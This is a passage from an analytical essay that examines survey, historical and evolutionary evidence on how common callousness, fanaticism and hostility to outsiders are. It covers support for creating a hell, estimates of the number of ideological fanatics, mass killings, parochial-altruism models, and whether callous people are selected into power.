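The British and American figures, roughly one person in ten, are the most trustworthy in the table, though they cover paid online workers rather than each country's whole population. They are high enough that a modest number of remaining careless answers would not fully account for them. The survey is much weaker evidence that any particular country is more punitive than another.

### Whether anyone would act on it

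Answering the survey could not create hell, so respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. In the games between groups, even slight ill will showed when players could do harm at no cost to themselves, and the same should be true of answers to these statements. But agreement doesn't tell us whether someone would devote her life to building a place of torment or would only press a button if it were in front of her and then lose interest.

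Support fell only a little when the statement said that the respondent would create the system, from 11–14 percent to 7–11 percent in the less punitive countries. People reluctant to do harm themselves should have been less willing to agree with this wording, so the small drop suggests either that few of them felt personally responsible or that they did not take the question seriously.

Research on other attitudes gives some reason to expect that few people who endorse extreme suffering would act to inflict it. For instance, most Americans who endorse political violence are unwilling to take part in it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but he is adamant that he would never want to carry it out, and studying human behaviour has made him reject the impulse behind it. Some of the people who endorsed hell may also have been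 describing an impulse rather than a considered view.

On the other hand, governments have often put such wishes into practice, for example by burning people alive or, in imperial China, executing them by slow slicing. States had practical reasons, since public agony frightens potential criminals and rebels. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the cruelty of many punishments, including those in Nazi and Soviet camps, went beyond what deterrence or extracting confessions required. If so, some of those in charge presumably thought the victims deserved it.

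A better survey would separate belief in deserved punishment from support for deterrence by asking whether people would still want a hell that nobody alive knew about, and that therefore could not deter anyone. It could also ask whether they would give up a day's pay to create it. One reader suggested having an AI model interview the most punitive respondents and gently challenge them to see how easily they changed their minds, which would help show whether they still hold these views on reflection.

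### The three marks of fanaticism

Ordinary retributivists want to punish a small number of serious criminals, and only for a limited time. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics may accept neither limit. It defines ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, usually because the person trusts a book, leader or party they believe can't be wrong; the division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"; and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence.

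Each of these features is a matter of degree, and the most dangerous fanatics have all three. A Nazi who lacked certainty might be talked out of his beliefs, and one who hated Jews but ruled out violence would leave them alone. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

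Religious certainty is very common, and a person can have it without ever wishing anyone harm. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, more than 90 percent of Pakistanis and more than half of Iranians agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science, and that their own religion is the only acceptable one.

In the six-country survey, people who wanted to create hell also tended to give fanatical answers. The strongest correlation, 0.37, was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. The correlation with sadism was 0.25, on a scale chosen because it doesn't mention deserved suffering. Squared, these correlations mean that sadism accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences in how people ranked on the hell statement, and the fanatical item for only about 14 percent. A habit of agreeing with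 statements could have produced part of both correlations. But the results fit the idea that many people who endorse extreme punishment are not especially cruel.

### Counting fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, are ideological fanatics. Few surveys measure all three features of fanaticism, so the paper mostly uses support for ideological violence as a proxy. The reasoning is that someone who justifies such violence must already be certain that its victims deserve it.

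| Group | Estimated fanatics | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million | American support for Christian "dominion" over society; African support for violence against civilians in defence of Christianity |
| Radical Islamists | About 400 million | Support for executing people who leave Islam, in a 2013 Pew report on 39 countries |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million | Very little data |
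| Communists and the far left | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25 percent of Chinese Communist Party members are true believers |

These estimates add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion people, and the researchers reduce this total because some people may belong to more than one group. As a check, they cite Gallup data from 2008 to 2010, which imply that about 760 million adults thought it was sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians.

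The figure for Muslims has the firmest basis. About 350 million people in the countries covered, which did not include Saudi Arabia or Iran, supported death for apostasy. Someone who wants the state to kill a neighbour for changing his religion shows strong certainty and a readiness to use violence. But he does not necessarily think that all outsiders are evil, and he may have nothing against people who were never Muslims.

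The evidence for the Christian figure is much weaker. About 50 million of these people are Americans who agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of society, a statement that doesn't mention violence. Another 100 million come from a survey of 19 African countries in 2008 and 2009, which the researchers extended to the whole continent. The essay cites no survey for the remaining 50 to 100 million people, who live in the rest of the world and make up between a quarter and two-fifths of the total.

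Support for violence is also a poor proxy for fanaticism. Most of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's nuclear-strike experiment approved of violence against civilians, but many of them did so to save American soldiers. People in other countries may likewise justify an attack because they think it will win a war or end an occupation, without considering the victims evil.

The researchers call their numbers rough approximations and say the total depends heavily on where they draw the line. Much of the data is also 10 to 20 years old. It seems safe to conclude that hundreds of millions of people have told pollsters that they support killing people for a religious or political cause. It is unknown how many of them are fanatics in the full sense, which requires all three features, because the polls mostly asked about one.

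### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

The essay's historical argument looks at what people did, which avoids the problem of insincere answers. The researchers listed 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths. Together these episodes killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten worst. The researchers judged that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including Stalin's rule, Mao's rule, and the Taiping Rebellion, in which a self-proclaimed messiah waged holy war in nineteenth-century China. The two exceptions were the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

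They also classified all episodes with more than 500,000 deaths. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these 253 million deaths, or 69 percent, and non-fanatical actors for 40 million, or 16 percent. The remaining 15 percent fall into neither category.

The count of eight depends partly on the researchers' decision to split the Second World War into three entries. If it were one entry, two other episodes would enter the top ten, and the number involving fanaticism could fall to six. Adjusting for world population would bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the count from eight to seven. With either change, fanaticism would still be involved in most of the worst atrocities.

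The choice of which deaths to count matters more. The list covers only intentional killing, because the researchers want to know what people valued for its own sake. It therefore leaves out 25 to 30 million famine deaths in British India and about 30 million deaths from Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which disastrous farming policies caused mass starvation. It also leaves out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, because most of those deaths came before 1800.

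If all of these deaths were included, with the Great Leap Forward counted as fanatical and the rest as non-fanatical, fanatics would be responsible for about 204 million of 340 million deaths, or 60 percent. The main finding still holds, but the list is misleading about how dangerous indifference is. Slave traders could cause deaths without hating their captives or thinking them evil, as long as they cared more about profit than about whether the captives lived.

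Calling a death "fanatical" also attributes everything that happened in an episode to ideology. A reader on the forum LessWrong compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would have trampled just as many people without him. He argued that the Mongols killed on an enormous scale simply to build an empire, and that Germany's grievances after 1918 might have led to another war under different leaders. He made an exception for cases such as Stalin's Great Purge, which served no useful purpose even for the Soviet state. The researchers replied that they never claimed ideology was the only cause, and that some atrocities, such as the Holocaust, probably would not have happened without it.

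The reply is convincing for the Holocaust, but the numbers don't show which deaths fanaticism caused and which would have happened anyway. The researchers made all the classifications themselves, and they point out that they aren't historians. Their category is also loose. When another reader raised the murder of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965 and 1966, which Western governments supported, the researchers attributed it largely to fanatical anti-communism. That may be right, but if nearly any cause counts as fanatical once people kill for it, fanatics will be responsible for most mass killing by definition.

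Even a perfect classification would mostly describe leaders. Hitler, Lenin and Mao all held fanatical views years before they took power, and each then commanded a state with millions of soldiers and officials. Some shared their leader's beliefs, while others wanted promotion or were afraid to refuse. Some Nazi party members who were at first only moderately antisemitic seem to have adopted harsher views because their careers depended on it. A regime can therefore kill millions even if only a small part of the population wants them dead.

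Most fanatics never control a state. The essay identifies only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule. Together they have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Even if all of their roughly 160 million people were fanatics, at least two-thirds of the estimated 500 million to 1 billion fanatics worldwide would live under governments that don't share their beliefs.

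## Why hostility to outsiders rises and falls

Surveys and experiments measure hostility to outsiders in one place at one time, usually in a peaceful country with working courts. Their results should hold almost anywhere if human nature fixes the share of people who are hostile. But if that share depends on circumstances, the results could be far off for a country at war, or for a future in which people are much richer or more powerful than they are now.

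One evolutionary account traces hostility to outsiders and generosity within the group to the same cause. Charles Darwin thought that tribes with many brave and loyal members would defeat other tribes and spread. If he was right, war may have favoured people who were kind to their own group and dangerous to outsiders.

### Four types of hunter-gatherer

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tested this idea by simulating 20 groups of hunter-gatherers with 26 members in each generation. One imaginary gene determines whether people are altruists, who give up something for their group, or non-altruists, and a second determines whether they are "parochial", meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant.

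| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes to shared goods and fights for the group | Contributes to shared goods and trades with outsiders |
| **Non-altruist** | Is hostile to outsiders but won't risk death in a fight | Trades with outsiders and contributes nothing |

In one model of conflict, groups meet in pairs once a generation. The chance that a meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other are tolerant, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 percent. A hostile meeting becomes a war only if one side is clearly stronger, because evenly matched groups avoid damaging fights. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, who do all the fighting. If those shares are 15 and 35 percent, that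 chance is 20 percent, so about one in ten of all meetings between these groups ends in war.

War kills 14 percent of the fighters on each side. If the stronger side wins, it also kills half of the remaining losers in this example, a share equal to 2.5 times the gap in fighters. The winners' children then fill the empty places.

Altruism and parochialism each do poorly alone. Altruists in a group without parochial members contribute to shared goods but never win any territory, so non-altruists have more children. Parochial people in a group without altruists miss out on trade, and nobody in their group is willing to fight. When many people have both traits, their group wins wars and expands. Each parochial altruist would still have more surviving children by behaving differently, even after accounting for the group's greater risk of defeat. The combination survives because groups with many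 parochial altruists replace groups with few.

The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 percent of people are parochial altruists and 24 percent of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6 percent of the population each generation. So the share of hostile people can change even in a model where genes determine hostility. But the switch between states can take up to 5,000 years, far too slow to explain why neighbours who have lived together for decades start killing each other within weeks.

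Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found such genes, and that teaching and upbringing can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people acquire these attitudes during their lives or over a few generations, is still possible.

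### How often early humans died in war

The model works only if war was common enough to affect who left descendants. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) combined 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of hunter-gatherer deaths caused by war, which averaged 14 percent. Bowles counted any attack by several members of one group on a member of another as war, so most of these deaths probably came from ambushes and raids rather than battles.

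He then calculated the largest sacrifice for the group that could have spread by helping it win wars. With his estimate of how often wars occurred filled in, the formula is

c* = 4·d·λ·[F/(1 − F) + 1/n].

Here c* is what the altruist gives up, as a share of average reproductive success, d is the share of deaths due to war, F measures how much groups differ genetically, n is the size of a group, and λ measures how much altruists improve a group's chance of winning. Bowles mostly sets λ at 2, which means that a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins about 60 percent of the time. Among the Tiwi of northern Australia, war caused 10 percent of deaths, which gives a c* of 6.4 percent. This is a large sacrifice, because without competition between groups, a sacrifice of only 3 percent would reduce altruists from 90 to 10 percent of a group in 150 generations.

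The share of deaths caused by war averaged 14 percent but varied widely between sites. It was zero at a site in Niger and 46 percent at one in Nubia, but only 3 percent at another site near the Nubian one. Bowles admits that archaeologists may be more eager to publish signs of violence than their absence, and that it is often impossible to tell from bones whether the killer was an outsider. But arrows often kill without touching bone, which biases the estimates downward.

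*Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) gives a more peaceful picture. It covers all 148 cases of killing that early ethnographers had described in 21 nomadic hunter-gatherer societies. In 55 percent of the cases with clear information, one person had killed one other. Men killed rivals for a woman, relatives avenged murders, and quarrels over insults or stolen honey turned deadly. About a third of the killings arose from disputes between groups, but 38 of those 50 cases came from one society, the Tiwi. In the other 20 societies, such disputes led to 15 percent of the killings. Only two killings in the whole sample were over borders or resources.

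In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that Fry and Söderberg had answered a different question from his. His model depends on the share of all deaths that came from conflict between groups, whether or not personal quarrels killed more people. The Tiwi, whom Fry and Söderberg treat as exceptionally violent, are below average in his data. He also argued that their sample understates past warfare because it leaves out settled hunter-gatherers, who often fought, and covers a period of stable climate when states were already suppressing local wars.

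Bowles is right that the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. But the motives that Fry and Söderberg recorded matter more for estimating how common hostility is than they do in his model. Two brothers who track down their sister's murderer in the next valley are fighting a war by his definition, but they may have no quarrel with anyone else there. Even if Bowles is right about the death rate, many of the killers may not have hated outsiders as such. The wider dispute is far from settled, and Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, calls the role of warfare one of the most contentious topics in the evolutionary sciences.

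### Whether people today fit the model

If war shaped human psychology in this way, people today should help their own group unconditionally. They should also attack outsiders without provocation, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and those who help most should attack most. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism*, compared these predictions with laboratory experiments. They found no support for unconditional help, mostly negative evidence on unprovoked attacks, and mixed evidence on whether those who help most also attack most.

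Fear explains attacks in the laboratory better than hatred does. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, had 176 people play a first-strike game. The players attacked out of fear but not out of spite, and they attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other group. But the groups were artificial, so the players had no history of conflict.

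Another defence of the model is that players may not have realised that attacking outsiders would help their own side. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* (Mifune, 2022) reports two experiments with Japanese students in which emphasising this benefit made no clear difference to aggression toward outsiders.

Böhm and colleagues tested the model on groups with real conflicts. They measured how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and how they divided it between a member of their own group and an outsider. The second measure resembles the task in the 60-country survey, but it also includes options for people who want to leave the outsider worse off. Among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs and 425 American partisans, both measures helped predict who would contribute to harming the other side. People who were generous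 to their own group and hostile to the other contributed most, as the model predicts. But the two measures, together with age and sex, explained only 12 percent of the variation among the fans and 4 percent among the partisans.

Across all their studies, 94 percent of 2,156 measurements fell into combinations that were even-handed or only "weakly parochial". At most about 6 percent were "strongly parochial", even though many participants faced a bitter rival or an armed enemy. In the simulation's warlike state, by contrast, two-thirds of people are ready to fight.

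### Why pure spite should be rare

Evolutionary theory gives a separate reason to expect that few people will harm others at a real cost to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours a social behaviour when

−C + R·B > 0.

C is how many fewer surviving offspring the actor has because of the behaviour, B is how many more the other individual has, and R is how closely the two are related. A spiteful act leaves both with fewer offspring, so C is positive and B is negative. The condition can then hold only if R is also negative.

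A negative R means that the actor shares fewer genes with the victim than with whoever benefits from the victim's loss. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, write it as

R = (Q_1 − Q_2)/(1 − Q_2),

where Q_1 is the chance that the actor and the victim share a gene, and Q_2 is the same chance for the actor and those who benefit. Someone who harms people at random is equally related to both, so R is zero and spite can't evolve. It can evolve only if the actor picks out less closely related victims and the benefit goes to closer relatives.

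These conditions are hard to meet. If Q_1 is zero and Q_2 is 0.075, about the typical genetic difference between neighbouring hunter-gatherer populations in Bowles's data, then R is about −0.08. The victim must then lose more than 12 times as much as the actor does, even if the entire benefit goes to the actor's own group.

Patel and colleagues argue that most harmful behaviour in nature is selfish rather than spiteful. An animal that holds a larger territory than it needs leaves more room for its own offspring by excluding rivals, though some biologists had suggested that it does so out of spite. The benefit of defeating a rival is greatest when only a few individuals compete for the same thing, because each then receives a larger share of what the rival loses. Male fig wasps, for instance, fight more fiercely when fewer males share a fig.

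Hamilton's condition concerns offspring and doesn't directly describe feelings. A man who enjoys ruining a competitor and then takes over his customers may be selfish in Hamilton's sense while feeling spite. People could also have evolved a taste for revenge because a fearsome reputation once protected their ancestors, and they may still have that taste when nobody can find out what they did. The theory therefore fits the low rates at which people openly pay to harm strangers, but it doesn't rule out the higher rates when they can do so secretly.

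### What war does to survivors

If hostility depends on circumstances, war should affect it strongly. In 2016 the economist Michal Bauer and his colleagues reviewed studies of people who had lived through wars in many countries. People exposed to more violence tended to take part in more community groups afterwards and to be more cooperative, mainly with members of their own group. Böhm and colleagues also consider it fairly well established that conflict makes people more generous to their own side, but they find the evidence on hostility to the other side much less clear.

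Researchers studied the Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia whose members often fight neighbouring groups across the border, to see whether conflict makes people more generous to their own group and more biased against enemies. Of 61 people from the border area, 54 percent had been involved in violent conflict in the past six months, compared with 16 percent of 50 people who lived several days' walk away. Those near the border were more generous to an unknown fellow Nyangatom (d = 0.40), but when they divided money between a Nyangatom and a member of an enemy group, they favoured their own side no more than those living farther away did.

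This doesn't show that war leaves hostility unchanged, because almost everyone in both areas already favoured their own side strongly. Of the 111 participants, 100 were classed as "weakly parochial". People far from the border may also have seen the conflict as being as serious as people near it did, since most Nyangatom have been directly affected by the violence, such as by losing a relative.

A comparison within individuals avoids some of these problems. Böhm and colleagues asked 236 Americans how much conflict they saw between pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims, or men and women. Participants favoured their own side slightly more in the pair where they saw the most conflict than in the pair where they saw the least (d = 0.14). They were equally generous to their own group in both. In the original model, a person is hostile either to all other groups or to none, so it cannot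 explain this result.

### How hostility spreads

People also become more hostile when they see others being hostile. In a Slovak experiment that Bauer and colleagues published in 2018, adolescents treated Roma much worse than fellow Slovaks only after a peer had set the example. Measuring only how they acted on their own would have missed most of the difference.

A simple calculation shows how much copying can matter. Suppose people act one after another, and each sees what the previous person did. If q is the chance of doing harm after seeing none, and r the chance after seeing some, the long-run share who do harm is

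q/(1 − r + q).

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 10 percent and r is 20 percent. About 11 percent of people then do harm. If r rises to 80 percent, that share triples to about 33 percent, even though q, the share who would do harm without an example to follow, has not changed. Two towns with the same number of people willing to start an attack could therefore have very different amounts of violence.

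Harsh social conditions may change personality more slowly. In 2025, Ingo Zettler, a psychologist who helped propose the Dark Factor, and his colleagues reported that people in countries and US states with more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence had somewhat higher D scores. One explanation is that people who grow up where cheats prosper learn to put themselves first and to justify it. But callous people also make a society more corrupt, and the people who volunteer for an online personality test may differ between countries. The study of Namibian herders is stronger evidence that hardship itself can increase spite.

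### Mass murder by ordinary men

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the murder of at least half a million Tutsis in about a hundred days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence, or 14 to 17 percent of adult Hutu men. By that estimate, more than four in five Hutu men did not join in, even though officials and armed gangs were urging them to.

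Straus also interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators. Many said other Hutus had pressured or threatened them, and others said they had feared the advancing Tutsi-led rebels or been angry about the killing of the president. Few described a long-standing hatred of Tutsis. Prisoners have a reason to blame pressure rather than themselves, so these accounts probably understate how many wanted Tutsis dead. Still, fear and obedience are plausible motives in a civil war, and they fit the experiments in which most people who strike first do so because they expect an attack.

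If one in five participants had wanted Tutsis dead as an end in itself, they would have been only about 3 percent of adult Hutu men. The one in five is a guess, and some men who hated Tutsis must not have taken part. But the estimate suggests that a genocide may not need more hatred than surveys find in peaceful countries, if the people who hate are in charge and can frighten or persuade others to help them. Fanatical ideologies make it easier to recruit reluctant men by making killing seem like their duty.

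### Forecasting people in new circumstances

Surveys are more useful for identifying who is relatively hostile than for predicting how many people will be hostile later. People's ranking on D stays fairly stable for years, but a change in circumstances can make everyone more or less hostile at once. If altruism weights follow a bell curve and 2.3 percent of people give outsiders a negative weight, lowering everyone's weight by 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the difference among the 236 Americans, would raise that share to 3.1 percent. Lowering it by one standard deviation would raise the share to 16 percent.

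Surveys taken in peacetime probably understate how many people would support harming an enemy if they were under threat themselves. Much of that support would come from fear, and some of it should fade if people learned that no attack was coming. Propaganda and the desire for revenge could make it last longer.

Abundance should reduce hostility that comes from competition for land, food or work. It would do less to reduce grudges or the belief that sinners deserve to suffer, because these don't depend on scarcity. People also compete for status, which economic growth can't provide for everyone. Richer countries today are also no more universalist than poorer ones.

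The effect of unchecked power is the hardest to predict, because it removes both the fear of attack and the fear of punishment. The one-sided first-strike games suggest that people who feel safe seldom attack, but the money-burning experiments suggest that people do more harm when nobody can hold them responsible. Being stronger may not make people feel safe if the weaker side can still strike. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, expected players to attack most when they faced a group, but the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. All of these games involved small sums and ended within hours, so they are weak evidence about how someone would act if they could harm millions of people for decades and nobody could stop them.

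## Whether people who gain power differ from everyone else

Surveys of the general population may not show how common callousness and hostility are among rulers, because rulers are not a random sample of the population. Some kinds of people want power more than others, some are better at getting and keeping it, and power may change the people who have it. Callous people could therefore be more or less common among the powerful than in the general population.

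### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a share p of the population has some trait, and that people with the trait are k times as likely to reach power as people without it. For every p·k people with the trait who reach power, 1 − p people without it do so as well. The trait's share among the powerful is therefore

kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If p is 3 percent and k is 3, the share is 0.09 divided by 1.06, or 8.5 percent. The chance that at least one of ten independent leaders has the trait then rises from 26 to 59 percent. The table gives the results for other values of k, with p still at 3 percent:

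| k | Share among the powerful | Chance of at least one in ten leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1 | 3% | 26% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 59% |
| 10 | 24% | 93% |

*What is malevolence?* reports the 3 percent as the share of Dark Factor website visitors who averaged at least 4 out of 5, and it may not hold for the general population. The k of 3 and the independence of the ten leaders are both assumptions. Leaders often choose their own deputies and successors, so if callous leaders prefer people like themselves, they will cluster. More groups of ten will then have no callous members, and a few will have many.

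The multiplier k is the product of the trait's effects at several stages. If people with the trait are 1.5 times as likely to seek power, and twice as likely to get it when they try, then k is 3. If they also stay in office twice as long, k doubles to 6 among the leaders in office at any one time. An obstacle at one stage can cancel an advantage at another.

Power might also cause people to develop the trait. If 5 percent of the leaders who started without it developed it in office, the share of leaders with the trait in the main example would rise from 8.5 to about 13 percent.

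### Who wants power

People with dark traits tend to care a lot about power, wealth and success, so we might expect many of them to go into politics. *Who Are the “Dark” Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) surveyed candidates after six German state elections and received 1,632 usable responses. The candidates rated six statements from 1 to 5, including "I want my rivals to fail". They averaged 2.50, 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had scored on the Dark Factor questionnaires.

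This gap is at least 70 percent of a standard deviation, which would be very large if both groups had answered the same questions. But the candidates answered a scale designed for politicians. Maier, Oschatz and colleagues explain in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Political Elites Aversive Personality Scale (PEAPS)* that it avoids extreme wording, and people agree more readily with mild statements. Nearly everyone who runs for office also wants their rivals to fail. Agreement counts as dark on all six of the scale's statements, whereas half of the D16's statements are reverse-scored, so a habit of agreeing would raise only the candidates' scores. Age should have lowered the candidates' scores, since they were 45 on average and dark traits tend to decline with age. Given these differences, the comparison can't show whether German politicians are darker than other Germans.

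The survey also gives no sign that extreme scores are especially common among candidates. Their scores nearly followed a bell curve, which implies that about 1.6 percent averaged 4 or more. The true share could be higher, because fewer than half of the candidates took part and some may have given flattering answers.

Research suggests that whether public office appeals to dishonest students depends on the country. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang gave university students in India a simple task on which they could cheat. Those who cheated were more likely to want government jobs, and so were those who behaved less generously in other games. Cheating on the task also predicted corruption among government workers. For example, The Copenhagen Post (2019) reports that workers who cheated more were more likely to claim pay for days when they hadn't turned up.

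The pattern reverses in Denmark. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) found that dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private-sector jobs. Students who wanted public-sector jobs cheated 10 percentage points less than those who wanted private-sector ones.

Both of these studies rely on what students said they wanted. A Chinese study followed people into their careers and used software to check 521,546 master's and doctoral dissertations for plagiarism. According to Anti-Corruption Portal's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), graduates who had plagiarised were more likely to enter public service and were promoted faster once there.

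For dishonesty, then, k seems to be above 1 in India and China and below 1 in Denmark, probably because a dishonest person can make more money from public office in countries where officials take bribes and rarely get caught. Someone who would take a bribe doesn't necessarily want anybody to suffer, so these results can't be applied directly to hostility. But they make it unlikely that k is the same in every society.

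### Managers and psychopaths

Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9 percent in samples from companies and professional organisations, compared with 1.9 percent in samples from the community. To find the k that these rates imply, we can rearrange the selection formula. If s is the trait's share in the selected group, then

k = [s/(1 − s)] / [p/(1 − p)].

If s is 12.9 percent and p is 1.9 percent, k is about 7.6. But the margin of error for s runs from 3.2 to 24.7 percent, so k could be anywhere from 1.7 to 17 even if the community rate were exactly right. Comparing the professionals with university students, whose rate was 8.1 percent, also gives a k of only about 1.7.

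The samples are a worse problem than the arithmetic. There were only three, with 668 people in total, and each was tested with a different instrument. Two of the samples were made up of people with little power over anyone. One was 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, who counted as psychopaths if they scored above a cut-off that about 7 percent of the population would pass on a scale of that kind. The other was 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency, almost half of whom had low-level jobs.

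The third sample is more relevant. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare used the standard clinical checklist to assess 203 American managers and executives, and reported in 2010 that eight of them, or about 4 percent, reached the cut-off for psychopathy. Studies that used the checklist or its short version found a combined rate of 1.2 percent, which would make k a little over 3. But with only eight cases, the true rate among such managers could easily be 2 percent or 8 percent. The managers' companies had also picked them for management training, so they may not resemble managers in general.

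Larger surveys have compared average levels of psychopathic traits across occupations. In one with 3,388 respondents, people in management scored higher than people who weren't. In an online survey of 5,400 people in Britain, chief executives ranked first and lawyers second, but priests were also in the top ten. Surveys like these can't show whether callous people rise to management or management makes people callous.

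### Following disagreeable people for 14 years

To find out which came first, researchers have to measure personality before people gain power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in two studies, reported in *People with disagreeable personalities*. Students at American universities took personality tests, and about 14 years later the researchers asked them about their rank, influence and control over subordinates. In the second study, they also questioned 540 of the participants' co-workers.

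Disagreeable students did not end up with more power. A student one standard deviation more disagreeable than average later had 0.05 standard deviations more power in one study of 457 participants and 0.02 more in another of 214. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Disagreeable people gained no advantage even in companies with a combative culture. Extraverted students did gain power, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both studies.

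The co-workers' answers help explain why being disagreeable made so little difference. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which went with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which went with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

These results may not apply to heads of state or founders of large companies, for two reasons. First, most participants were still in their late thirties, and probably few ran large organizations. Second, being unkind can hurt a disagreeable manager's chances of promotion, which depends on the goodwill of colleagues. A founder who controls most of the voting shares, or a general with loyal troops, needs that goodwill much less. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly address electoral politics, though he suspects that disagreeable politicians also have trouble keeping allies.

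The German survey gives some support to that suspicion. Candidates who won seats scored about 0.13 points lower on the dark-trait scale than losing candidates of similar age, sex and politics. Maier and colleagues found that the gap disappeared when they adjusted for general personality traits such as honesty and agreeableness. But those traits overlap so much with the Dark Factor that adjusting for them removes part of what we want to compare. Candidates with higher dark-trait scores had no electoral advantage in either analysis.

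Prominent politicians may be different. In another study, experts rated 49 leading candidates from 22 countries on three dark traits. The average was 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 3.6 on the Germans' scale from 1 to 5, which is more than a point above the Germans' average. Politicians with stronger dark traits may be more likely to become leading candidates. But experts may judge famous politicians more harshly than politicians judge themselves, and an aggressive campaign can make a fairly ordinary person look ruthless.

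### Weak links and extreme positions

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation appeared among men but was largely absent among women. Leaders with such tendencies were slightly less effective. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms write that the tendency for psychopathic people to become leaders is nowhere near as strong as the media suggest.

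*Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists also become leaders more often, but that extraversion explains this link. Groups may choose narcissists for being outgoing and confident, without noticing or wanting their other traits. Narcissists were no more effective as leaders than other people.

A weak correlation can have a large effect at the very top. Suppose that dark traits and success in gaining power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.1. The 3 percent of people with the strongest dark traits would then make up about 5 percent of the most powerful 1 percent of the population, and about 8 percent of the most powerful millionth, where k is nearly 3. A study of ordinary careers might not detect a correlation this weak, and the larger study by Anderson and colleagues cannot rule out one slightly stronger.

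This calculation assumes that the relationship is equally strong at every level, which may be wrong. Landay and her colleagues found small but consistent curves in it. In their summary, she and Harms suggest that moderate psychopathic tendencies may make a leader most effective, since some boldness helps with hard decisions but too much recklessness and nastiness does harm. The most extreme psychopaths may therefore be fired or imprisoned long before they can reach the top.

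Sweden shows that a democracy can select its politicians well in other respects. A 2016 draft of a study by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues reports that municipal politicians are on average smarter and better leaders than the population they represent. The later version, *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), finds that this is true even among people from the same family background, and that politicians come from all social classes about equally. These results are about competence, though, and a competent politician can be kind or cruel, and cleverness would make a cruel one more dangerous.

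### Dictators

Many people believe that power attracts cruel people, mainly because of dictators. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several others who showed strong signs of narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler reportedly had footage of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him played repeatedly.

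We can't estimate k from these men, because a list of cruel dictators leaves out the dictators who weren't cruel. Althaus and Baumann name several autocrats who seem to have been more benevolent, including Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev. They add that historians may look harder for a dark personality in a leader who caused great harm, and overlook one in a leader who did good.

There is still a plausible reason to expect a higher k in dictatorships. A politician in a working democracy needs allies and can't murder them, whereas Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends. Where rivals settle disputes by killing each other, people who feel no guilt have an advantage in both gaining and keeping power. *What is malevolence?* likewise argues that people with strong dark traits may keep power longer. Because personal rule can last for decades, a few callous rulers could account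 for a large share of the years people spend under dictatorship.

### Whether power corrupts

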